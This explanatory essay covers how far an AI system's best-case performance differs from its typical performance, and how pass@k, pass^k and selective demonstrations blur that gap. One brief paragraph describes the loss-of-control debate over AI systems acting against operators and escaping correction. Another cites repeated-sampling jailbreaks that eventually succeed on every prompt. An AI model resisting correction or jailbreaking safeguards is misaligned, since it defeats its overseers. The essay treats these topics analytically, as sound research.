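# Peak versus typical performance in AI capability demonstrations

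## What separates an AI system's peak performance from its typical performance?

An AI system's peak performance is the best result it reaches over many attempts, with the best settings and help available. Its typical performance is the result to expect from one ordinary attempt that nobody has selected for its outcome. The two are the same for most older software. A spreadsheet that adds up a column correctly today will do so tomorrow. They can differ widely for systems built on large language models, which generate text piece by piece and can operate a computer by writing commands. Some of the public disagreement about what AI can do arises because one person is describing peak performance and another is describing typical performance.

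Suppose a coding agent, meaning a language model set up to work on software without supervision, fixes a particular bug in one out of five runs on average, where a run is a complete attempt from a fresh start. Its success rate on this task, p, is then 0.2. Someone who wants to film the agent fixing the bug only has to keep trying, because the chance of at least one success in twenty runs is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. Filming a failure will usually take only one run. Neither film needs a misleading cut or a false caption, but the success shows only that p is above zero, and the failure only that p is below one.

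A verifier decides whether the bug is fixed. Here it is the project's test suite, but in other cases it could be a proof checker or a human expert. The agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In this case, the harness lets the model open files and run the tests. The model and harness can come from different companies. For example, *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on operations research (planning and optimisation problems), ran a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code, a harness made by Anthropic. The success rate p depends on both the model and the harness, so the same model may have a different p in another harness.

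A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a verifier, and its headline score is usually an average over the tasks. A score of 20% could mean that the system solves each task on one run in five. It could also mean that the system always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case more attempts would not help and peak and typical performance would be the same. Telling these cases apart requires running the same tasks again.

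### Why two runs of the same task differ

A language model produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. Each drawn token is added to the text the model uses to compute its next scores, so an unusual draw early in a run can lead the coding agent to open a different file and settle on a different theory of the bug.

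A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where always choosing the highest-scoring token should in theory remove the randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City, and the responses diverged further from there.

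The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The text one user receives therefore depends, very slightly, on how busy the server is. When He and colleagues substituted routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, these routines increased generation time from 26 seconds to 42.

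Changing the number or type of processors has a similar effect, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The problem is worst in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering, because a rounding difference at an early token can change the reasoning that follows.

Repeatability is different from reliability, which means succeeding on nearly every attempt, including when wording or conditions change slightly. With fully deterministic arithmetic and temperature zero, the coding agent would either always fix the bug or never fix it when given exactly the same request in exactly the same environment, but rephrasing the request could change the outcome.

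An agent's environment also usually changes between runs. Websites load slowly, and outside services return different data from one hour to the next. *EnvPilot* (2026) tested an agent that installs and configures software. At temperature zero, the agent solved 84, 78 and 87 of the same 112 tasks in three trials, which the paper attributes partly to network delays and varying responses from these services. The effect of removing one component was still visible, because the reduced agent solved at most 72 tasks, fewer than the full agent solved in its worst trial.

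All these causes have a larger effect on long tasks. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests the built-in screens of cars, and reports five runs of each of six test scenarios. Scenarios of one to three navigation steps gave the same result in every run, while those of more than seven steps gave unstable results. Most of the variation came from runs that stopped with an error before reaching a verdict. When the agent did reach a verdict on a scenario, it was the same each time. It is unsurprising that longer scenarios were less stable, since an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake would complete three steps 86% of the time and ten steps 60% of the time.

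The verifier can also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, uses a language model to judge whether each run succeeded. When the model judged the same finished transcripts three times, the total scores differed by up to 1.9 percentage points because its verdicts on some runs changed.

Benchmark totals hide much of the variation between runs, because gains and losses on individual tasks cancel. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, notes that two runs can have nearly identical totals and still disagree on a meaningful share of the tasks. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports one such pair, in which its baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature zero and solved 88 the first time and 91 the second. Six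 of the tasks it solved in the first run failed in the second, and it solved nine of the twelve it had first failed. A list of tasks the agent could not do, based on the first run alone, would therefore have been mostly wrong. Two runs are too few to show how large such swings usually are, and the paper does not claim to show this.

Some evidence points the other way. *ContractBench* (2026), whose tasks involve expiry times and limits on how often an agent may call a service, covers 733 pairings of a model with a task. In 86.6% of them, every run (usually three) gave the same result. Three matching results are weak evidence about any single pairing, since a system that succeeds one time in twenty will fail three times in a row about 86% of the time. But most of the disagreements came from eight tasks with tight timing, and results on the other 25 hardly varied. This suggests that many success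 rates are close to zero or one, and that the agent with p = 0.2 represents a particular class of tasks near the limit of what a system can do.

Repeating runs costs money, and researchers often don't do it. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, ran each configuration once per bug in its main experiment. The paper acknowledges that chance may determine whether any individual bug counts as solved. The researchers did repeat part of the experiment to check the totals.

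### Two meanings of "it can do this"

It is true that the agent with p = 0.2 can fix the bug if "can" means that it has done so at least once, but false if "can" means that it would do so whenever asked. Researchers measure the first sense with pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second with pass^k, which counts it as solved only if all k attempts succeed.

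Philosophers were arguing about this gap long before language models. In 1975 Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and cannot repeat it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on ability, Kenny held that this player never had the ability to hit the bull, so doing something does not prove that one is able to do it. He was arguing against the theory that ability is a kind of possibility. On the simplest version of that theory, a single fluke would prove ability, because whatever actually happens is possible.

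In reply, Romy Jaster proposes a "success view", on which a person has an ability if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do the thing. This also covers the reverse case, in which a good golfer misses an easy putt but is still able to make such putts. The account fits software rather well if "intends to" is replaced with "is told to". Ability then becomes a success rate above some threshold, and a film of one run, good or bad, cannot settle whether a system has it. The view doesn't specify the threshold or which situations are relevant, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about both.

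*Does Success Entail Ability?*, by the philosopher David Boylan, helps explain why a film of success persuades people so easily. Once a bad darts player has hit the bull, it is hard to resist saying "he was able to hit it on that throw". Before the throw, "he can hit it" is a much stronger claim, because it implies that the hit is within his control. Boylan concludes that success does not strictly entail ability, even though the past-tense inference sounds compelling. People watch a recorded demonstration after the system has succeeded, so they accept that it was able to do the task and slide from there to believing that it can.

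In Kenny's second example, a person faced with a set of face-down playing cards can pick out a card that is either red or black on request, but cannot pick out a red one on request, or a black one. Similarly, if the coding agent writes five separate fixes, there is a 67% chance that at least one works, but the agent cannot hand over a working one on request unless something tells the good fixes from the bad. A trustworthy test suite can do this, which makes the weaker sense of "can" quite useful, but without one a person has to check all five fixes.

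Performance also depends on circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* entry distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but is in no position to serve now. A model without a harness that can run code is in a similar position, and so, perhaps, is a model whose operators have not yet found the right instructions. Elicitation is the work of finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's best results. Peak performance as defined above therefore combines better conditions, which can raise the success rate of every later run, with a lucky draw among many runs, which does not change the success rate.

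### Maximum and typical performance in people

Work psychologists made a similar distinction for employees. Lee Cronbach divided selection tests into those of maximum performance, such as tests of knowledge or skill, and those of typical performance, which measure "not what the person can do but what he does". In 1988, Paul Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli applied the distinction to the job performance of supermarket cashiers. They measured maximum performance by having cashiers ring up a standard set of groceries as quickly and accurately as possible while someone watched, and typical performance from electronic checkout records of ordinary shifts. The correlations between the two measures were low, so a cashier's rank under observation was a poor guide to their rank on a normal day.

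*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) describes how Sackett and his colleagues distinguished maximum from typical performance. People show maximum performance when they know they are being evaluated, have been told to try hard, and only need to keep up the effort briefly. They show typical performance when they are unaware of any evaluation, haven't been told to do their best, and are measured over a long period. The proposed explanation is that nearly everyone is motivated to try when observed, so the remaining differences reflect ability. Klehe and Latham tested this on 167 business students, whose classmates rated their teamwork over a first term and over five days of maximum effort. Ability and motivation both predicted typical performance, but only ability predicted maximum performance.

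The size of the gap in people remains unclear. Sackett judged in 2007 that few studies had measured both kinds of performance in comparable ways. Beus and Whitman (2012) pooled the existing research in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* and found that the relationship varied with task complexity, the type of measure and the study setting.

The parallel with AI is looser than the shared terms suggest. A cashier slows down on a quiet afternoon because she has no reason to hurry, but the coding agent can fail its next run because the software drew a different token. Klehe and Latham also fault studies that treated a person's best day under ordinary conditions as the maximum, which is a common way to arrive at a peak figure in AI. The warning about selection still applies. An employer who hires on a test of maximum performance has not measured how the person will perform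 from day to day, and the same is true of a firm that buys an AI system on the strength of its best run.

### The dispute over loss of control

The choice of measure matters more in arguments about loss of control, a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Some people point to what systems have done at their best and argue that a dangerous act might need to succeed only once. Others point to how often the same systems fail and argue that staying beyond human control would take a long run of successes with few mistakes. Both sides can accept p = 0.2 for the coding agent and still disagree about how worried to be, because they differ over how many attempts a system would get and how much a failed attempt would set it back.

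## What do pass@k, best-of-n and pass^k measure?

Pass@k and pass^k both follow from the success rate p on a single task. Suppose the coding agent makes k attempts at the same bug. It fails each attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one attempt succeeds. The chance that all k attempts succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. For one task, then:

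$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

With p = 0.2 and five attempts, pass@5 is 67% and pass^5 is 0.03%. With a single attempt, both measures equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% on any task the agent ever solves, and pass^k falls towards zero on any task it ever fails.

Multiplying probabilities like this is valid only if the attempts are independent, meaning that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. An agent that handles refunds might find on its second attempt that its first attempt already refunded the customer. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) therefore reset the company database before every attempt in their test of business agents.

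A large k can make a weak system look strong. *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk* (Brooker, 2026) gives the example of a twenty-sided die. If rolling one particular number counts as a pass, the die has a pass@100 of 99.4%, although it passes on only 5% of rolls. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, calls the measure "exponentially forgiving" and notes that people who get one success in ten tries usually conclude that the agent is junk. This does little harm for a single task, since anyone who knows k can calculate p from pass@k, but nobody can do the same from an average over many tasks.

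### Estimating the measures from a set of runs

In practice p is unknown, so a researcher runs the agent n times on a task and estimates from the number of successes, c. Simply substituting c/n for p gives a biased estimate of pass@k. Suppose p is 0.5, so that pass@2 is 75%, and the researcher makes two runs. Both runs fail a quarter of the time, giving an estimate of 0%. One succeeds half the time, giving 75%, and both succeed the remaining quarter of the time, giving 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%, below the true 75%. Adding more tasks to the benchmark doesn't help, because the estimate is biased in the same direction on each of them.

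Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, give an estimator without this bias. It considers every possible way of choosing k of the n finished runs. If C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, then C(n−c,k) of the choices contain only failures and C(c,k) contain only successes. The estimates for one task are:

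$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{C(n-c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{C(c,\,k)}{C(n,\,k)}$$

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the formula for pass^k three years later. Both formulas work because every set of k runs is an equally fair sample of k independent attempts. In the two-run example, the pass@2 estimates become 0%, 100% and 100%, and their average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the correct 75%.

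Suppose the agent succeeds in 5 of 20 runs and the researcher wants pass@5 and pass^5. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs from twenty, and 3,003 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 3,003/15,504, or about 81%. Only one choice contains only successes, so pass^5 is 1/15,504, or about 0.006%. Substituting c/n (5/20) for p would give 76% and 0.098% instead.

*Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), a short guide for developers, uses the shortcut (c/n)^k for pass^k. In the example above, the shortcut gives fifteen times the unbiased estimate. The error is small when there are many more runs than k. In the guide's own example, with 70 successes in 100 runs and k = 3, the shortcut gives 34.3% and the unbiased formula 33.9%. Unbiased estimates can still be very imprecise. With four successes instead of five in the earlier example, the estimate of pass^5 would have been exactly zero. Chen and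 colleagues made 200 runs per task to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

### Why the spread of success rates matters

A benchmark's pass@k or pass^k is calculated for each task and then averaged across tasks. Averaging the success rates first and then applying the formula gives a different and usually misleading answer. The table shows three imaginary benchmarks with the same pass@1.

| Success rates across the tasks | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^10 |
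|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.5 | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 | 50% | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The system in the first row can solve almost every task in its benchmark within ten attempts, but it isn't reliable on any of them. The system in the last row solves half of its tasks every time, and extra attempts don't help it solve the rest.

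Real benchmarks mix problems of different difficulty. Chen and colleagues show three of their programming problems, which Codex solved in a single attempt with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 attempts at each, Codex would almost certainly solve the first two at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the third. With five attempts at each, it would get all five right 59% of the time on the first problem and almost never on the other two.

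Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k with customer service in mind, where an agent has one chance with each customer and many customers ask for the same thing in different words. In their benchmark, τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants to return goods or change a flight. The verifier checks that the company's database matches the one correct state at the end of the conversation, and that the agent gave the customer any information requested. GPT-4o, the best of the twelve models they tested in 2024, solved 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks in an average attempt. Its pass^8 on retail tasks was just under 25%.

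That result was a fair warning to anyone about to put such an agent in front of customers, but GPT-4o must also have succeeded nearly every time on a group of the retail tasks. If it had had p = 0.612 on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, and the actual figure was more than ten times higher.

A larger experiment on software shows the same pattern. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues with test suites to check the fixes. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations on the whole benchmark ten times. The model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness, at one of the temperature settings, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every issue had had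 the same success rate, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%. If the agent had always fixed some issues and never fixed the rest, both would have been 34.4%. So the agent nearly always fixed some issues, never fixed many others, and had a sizeable group in between where the outcome of a run depended on chance.

### Best-of-n depends on the picker

Pass@k assumes a perfect verifier. Best-of-n ends with a single output, so its success rate depends on whatever does the picking.

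Suppose the agent with p = 0.2 produces five outputs. With a perfect picker, best-of-5 equals pass@5, or 67%. Picking at random gives 20%, the same as a single attempt.

A majority vote takes the most common answer, which can be more or less accurate than picking an attempt at random. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the correct answer needs at least three votes out of five, which happens only 6% of the time at p = 0.2 and 68% of the time at p = 0.6. With 101 attempts, the vote is almost never right at p = 0.2 and is right about 98% of the time at p = 0.6. Voting works better when wrong answers are scattered, since a correct answer with a fifth of the votes can win if no wrong answer has more than a tenth. Voting makes a system give its most common answer more consistently, but it doesn't help when the correct answer is much less common than a wrong one.

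Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing among outputs from a version of Codex with extra training on complete functions. The model solved 37.7% of 164 short programming problems with one output each. It solved 77.5% with 100 outputs each when the benchmark's own tests were used to pick the best one. Picking the output with the highest average log-probability per token, a rough measure of the model's confidence, gave a score of 44.5%. Picking by confidence therefore achieved only about a sixth of the gain from picking with the tests. A programmer who wants code completed as they type has no tests to run, so their situation is much closer to the 44.5% case.

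The best settings can also depend on the measure. For one small Codex model, pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make outputs more varied, so 100 attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A published pass@1 and pass@100 may therefore describe the same model under different settings. But low temperatures aren't always best for single attempts. In one of the harnesses that Bjarnason and colleagues used, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0.

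Most verifiers fall between perfect and random. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct fix but also accepts 5% of wrong ones, and the agent submits the first fix that passes. At p = 0.2, about 83% of the fixes it submits are correct. At p = 0.01, only 17% are, because the agent produces 99 wrong fixes for every correct one, and about five of those 99 pass. Making more attempts raises the chance that something passes but doesn't change these percentages. Verifier errors therefore matter most on tasks with a low success rate, where repeated attempts seem most useful.

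Such errors are common enough to matter. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) reports that 11.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller relative of SWE-bench Verified, had tests that could give different verdicts on the same fix. It also examines 122 competitive programming problems from CodeContests that came with solutions listed as correct. For 35 of them, at least one of those solutions failed the tests. In τ-bench, an agent can pass even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm. A verifier can also reject good work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in τ-bench's successor on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The benchmark scored the run as a failure, although the customer would have been better off.

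A correct final result can also come from a weak process. *AgentLens* (2026) examined 1,815 runs on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% of the passing runs as "lucky" for this reason. The share for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 23.2%. Lucky runs count as successes because they fixed the issue, but it is less certain that the same agent could fix a slightly different one. A verifier that checks only the final code can't distinguish lucky runs from other passing runs.

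Best-of-n also makes it unclear what counts as one attempt. A developer with a good test suite can build the suite into the harness, so that the agent writes five fixes, tests them all and submits one that passes. The customer sees a single attempt. If the tests are perfect, the pass@1 of the new system equals the pass@5 of the agent inside it. Reporting this score is honest if the customer gets the same system, but two pass@1 scores are comparable only if they count attempts in the same way.

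### Repeated sampling on a large scale

Brown and colleagues went far beyond five attempts, giving language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, and up to 250 per issue in SWE-bench Lite. They called the share of problems with at least one correct output "coverage", which is the same as pass@k.

Coverage kept rising over thousands of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a DeepSeek model went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. Pythia-160M, a tiny model even by 2024 standards, went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems with 10,000 attempts. But no Pythia model solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, possibly because the models were trained on little code.

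Test suites can pick out correct programs, and a proof checker can pick out correct proofs written in the formal language Lean. Ordinary mathematics problems had neither, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority voting and with reward models, which are trained to score the quality of an answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage on the mathematics problems (the share with at least one correct answer among the attempts) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the most improved selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

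The verifier for coverage checked only the final answer, so it could not rule out that the rare correct answers were lucky guesses. Brown and colleagues examined the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to school mathematics problems and judged over 90% of it sound. Fifteen of these answers came from problems that the model got right at most a tenth of the time. Eleven of the fifteen had sound reasoning, one did not, and the other three were for a problem whose answer key was wrong. The sample is small, but it suggests that even on problems the model rarely solved, a better selection method would have had soundly reasoned answers to choose.

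Coverage across a whole benchmark also rose much more slowly than expected. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across a benchmark, progress often followed a power law instead, in which each tenfold increase in attempts has the same proportional effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the spread of success rates across tasks. Easy tasks are solved almost immediately, so nearly all the remaining failures come from tasks with very small p.

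The benchmark with evenly spread success rates in the table above shows how this works. Its unsolved share after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over all values of p:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If the tasks' success probabilities p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 9% of tasks are still unsolved after ten attempts, 1% after a hundred and 0.1% after a thousand. If every task had p = 0.5, ten attempts would leave only 0.1% unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) once k is large. An even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 0.5, more tasks are nearly impossible, and ten times as many attempts cut the unsolved share only by a factor of about three.

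They checked this against the Pythia results and against data on jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. On individual problems and prompts, the failure rate fell exponentially, as expected. The theory also explains why Llama 3 8B had not followed a power law under jailbreaking. The attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there was no tail of nearly impossible prompts to make the average failure rate fall more slowly.

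This lets researchers forecast peak performance without making 10,000 attempts at every task. They can make fewer, fit a curve to the spread of success rates and calculate what a larger number would achieve. In tests on artificial data with a known answer, the method predicted the exponent b with about a tenth of the error of the usual approach. The forecast still depends on a guess about how many of the tasks with no successes so far have a tiny p and how many have p = 0, which can't be determined from the data.

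### How many runs does a claim need?

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is q, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)^n. The largest q that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent has no failures in n runs, its failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability therefore takes about 300 clean runs (exactly 299), and a claim of 99.9% takes about 3,000. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14%. If there is a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the 99% claim takes about 475 runs.

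The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has never succeeded. After twenty failures in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), and an agent with p = 0.14 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the next twenty runs. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, which is more attempts than most people make before saying that an AI system "cannot" do something.

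A long series of failures may also mean that the task is faulty. Anthropic advises developers that if a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems, and the only problem it failed every time was the one with a wrong answer in the key.

The rule of three has two conditions. First, the runs must resemble the use that the claim is about. Three hundred runs of one task without a failure support a claim about that task. To support a claim about the average over a kind of task, the 300 runs could instead be one run each of randomly chosen tasks of that kind. Second, n must include every run anyone made, which a viewer of a recorded demonstration cannot check.

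Comparing two systems raises a related problem, because a benchmark total changes from one run to the next. If the runs are independent, the standard deviation of the total over N tasks is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{N}}$$

where the bar means an average over the tasks. A task with p = 0 or p = 1 adds nothing, and a task with p = 0.5 adds the most. For 500 tasks that all have p = 0.5, σ is 2.2 percentage points, and for the all-or-nothing benchmark it is zero.

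In the 60,000 runs that Bjarnason and colleagues collected, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model, harness and temperature. Runs still varied at temperature zero. In one pair of runs at that setting, Qwen3-32B's outputs diverged at the 94th token. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

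Papers often announce improvements of two or three points based on one run per system. With the median σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a real improvement of five points takes two runs of each system, detecting two points takes about nine, and detecting one point takes 36. These figures are for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. The choice of harness can change a score far more than rerunning does. Devstral-2 averaged about 64% in one of their harnesses and about 35% in the other.

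An agent's total score can have a small σ across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of an early coding agent, also called SWE-agent, on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the issues, but the agent solved 32.7% of them in at least one of the six runs.

### Choosing a measure

Pass@k is the right measure for a search in which answers are easy to check and failures do little harm. Someone looking for a formal proof needs only one, and the proof checker will reject invalid attempts, so the relevant k is the number of attempts they can afford. The first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so a cheap model with a low p can beat an expensive one. In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model five attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, and it solved 29.6% of them for $10.80. Claude 3.5 Sonnet,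 with one attempt per issue in the same harness, solved 26.7% for $51. Even Brooker accepts pass@k for simple tasks with a reliable evaluator and no human waiting for the result.

When a model is used once, as when a programmer asks for a fix and will read whatever comes back, pass@1 is the right measure, averaged over enough runs to be reliable. If the harness makes several attempts internally and picks one, the success rate of the attempt it returns is the relevant measure.

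Pass^k suits an agent that repeats the same job without supervision, such as one that processes a particular kind of refund all day. The value of k should be roughly the number of jobs between human checks. Few published scores use a k nearly that large, so a pass^8 of 90% would still be weak evidence of how reliably an agent handles a thousand refunds between checks.

Pass^k can also mislead when the tasks vary, because it measures repeated success on a single task. In the benchmark where half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0, pass^10 is 50%, but an agent given ten tasks chosen at random will complete all ten only 0.1% of the time, the same as if every task had p = 0.5. When a given number of tasks are chosen at random, the chance of completing them all depends only on pass@1. However, the owner of the all-or-nothing agent can find out which tasks it fails and stop assigning them,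 which wouldn't help with an agent that has p = 0.5 on every task.

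## How does a demonstration come to show the best case?

A developer may make many attempts before getting the result shown in a demonstration, and viewers usually don't know how many. The developer may also have chosen a favourable task, edited the recording, had an expert steer the system, built a better harness, or paid for far more computation than a customer would. Some of these raise the success rate, while others only hide failures. They often occur together, and a viewer who wants to estimate typical performance has to correct for each of them.

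### Choosing among outputs

An early example is the news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, written by GPT-2, that OpenAI used to introduce the language model in February 2019. OpenAI disclosed that the story took ten tries, that it had picked its samples by hand, and that GPT-2 wrote something reasonable about half the time on subjects common in its training data. That estimate was more informative than the story. If each try has a 50% chance of producing a reasonable text, ten tries produce at least one 99.9% of the time. With a 20% chance, they still do so 89% of the time, so one good story isn't enough to tell which rate is correct.

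The model can also select its own best answer. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* describes how MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions, ran xAI's Grok 4 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. For each solution, Grok 4 wrote 32 answers and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. Human graders saw only the winner. The score was 12%. A single unselected answer would probably have done worse, because the contest requires proofs and most of the discarded answers gave only a final result. xAI then supplied a short prompt it had used in training, and the score rose to 21%. MathArena published both scores and explained the difference, but someone who saw either one quoted alone as "Grok 4's score" would not know that each graded answer had been selected from 32.

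### Choosing among tasks

Choosing which tasks to show can make a system look strong even if it gets only one attempt at each. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success. OpenAI did not disclose how much human guidance the model had received, what the failed attempts had cost, or how many problems it had failed to solve, so readers cannot tell from the announcement whether it solved ten problems out of twelve or ten out of a thousand.

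The mathematician Terence Tao complained about AI mathematics in general that "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom quote him in *FrontierMath Erdős* and set out to count the failures as well as the successes. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Paul Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures he considered difficult and interesting from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof or disproof in Lean that passed a proof checker. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and four other models resolved none.

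Epoch AI, the research institute behind the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various changes to the agent. The table includes the original run.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others, tried two to five times each | 0 of 172 | |

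Astra had now resolved five conjectures at least once. The total cost was over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Someone with these records could truthfully announce that an AI had settled an open Erdős problem for $47, that it had settled five of them, or that it had failed on 97% of the set. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) treats only the 3% success rate as a benchmark score, because the later attempts did not follow a fixed protocol. The observed success rates average about 4.7% over all 68 conjectures, which is a rough guess at the success rate of a single attempt with a larger budget.

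The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look because most of those conjectures had about three attempts each. A system that succeeds 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row. Conjectures 548 and 571 could easily have been zeros too.

By 29 October 2026 the number of solved conjectures had risen to 17, according to the tally on the benchmark's page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. The figure for the same 68 problems is therefore 2, 5 or 17, depending on how much searching it includes. The 17 is not a success rate for any one model, because the tally counts solutions by anyone, with or without AI, and includes work by other systems and possibly by people.

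A developer can report how many cases it tried without building a benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives results for 15 target molecules. Two Claude models achieved hit rates (the share of designs that counted as successes) of more than 20% over the whole set, but the rates for individual targets ranged from 0% to 90%. A demonstration that showed only the best target would have made protein design look nearly solved.

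### Changing the harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that the same model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for every company's model, and in it the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the context window.

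| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
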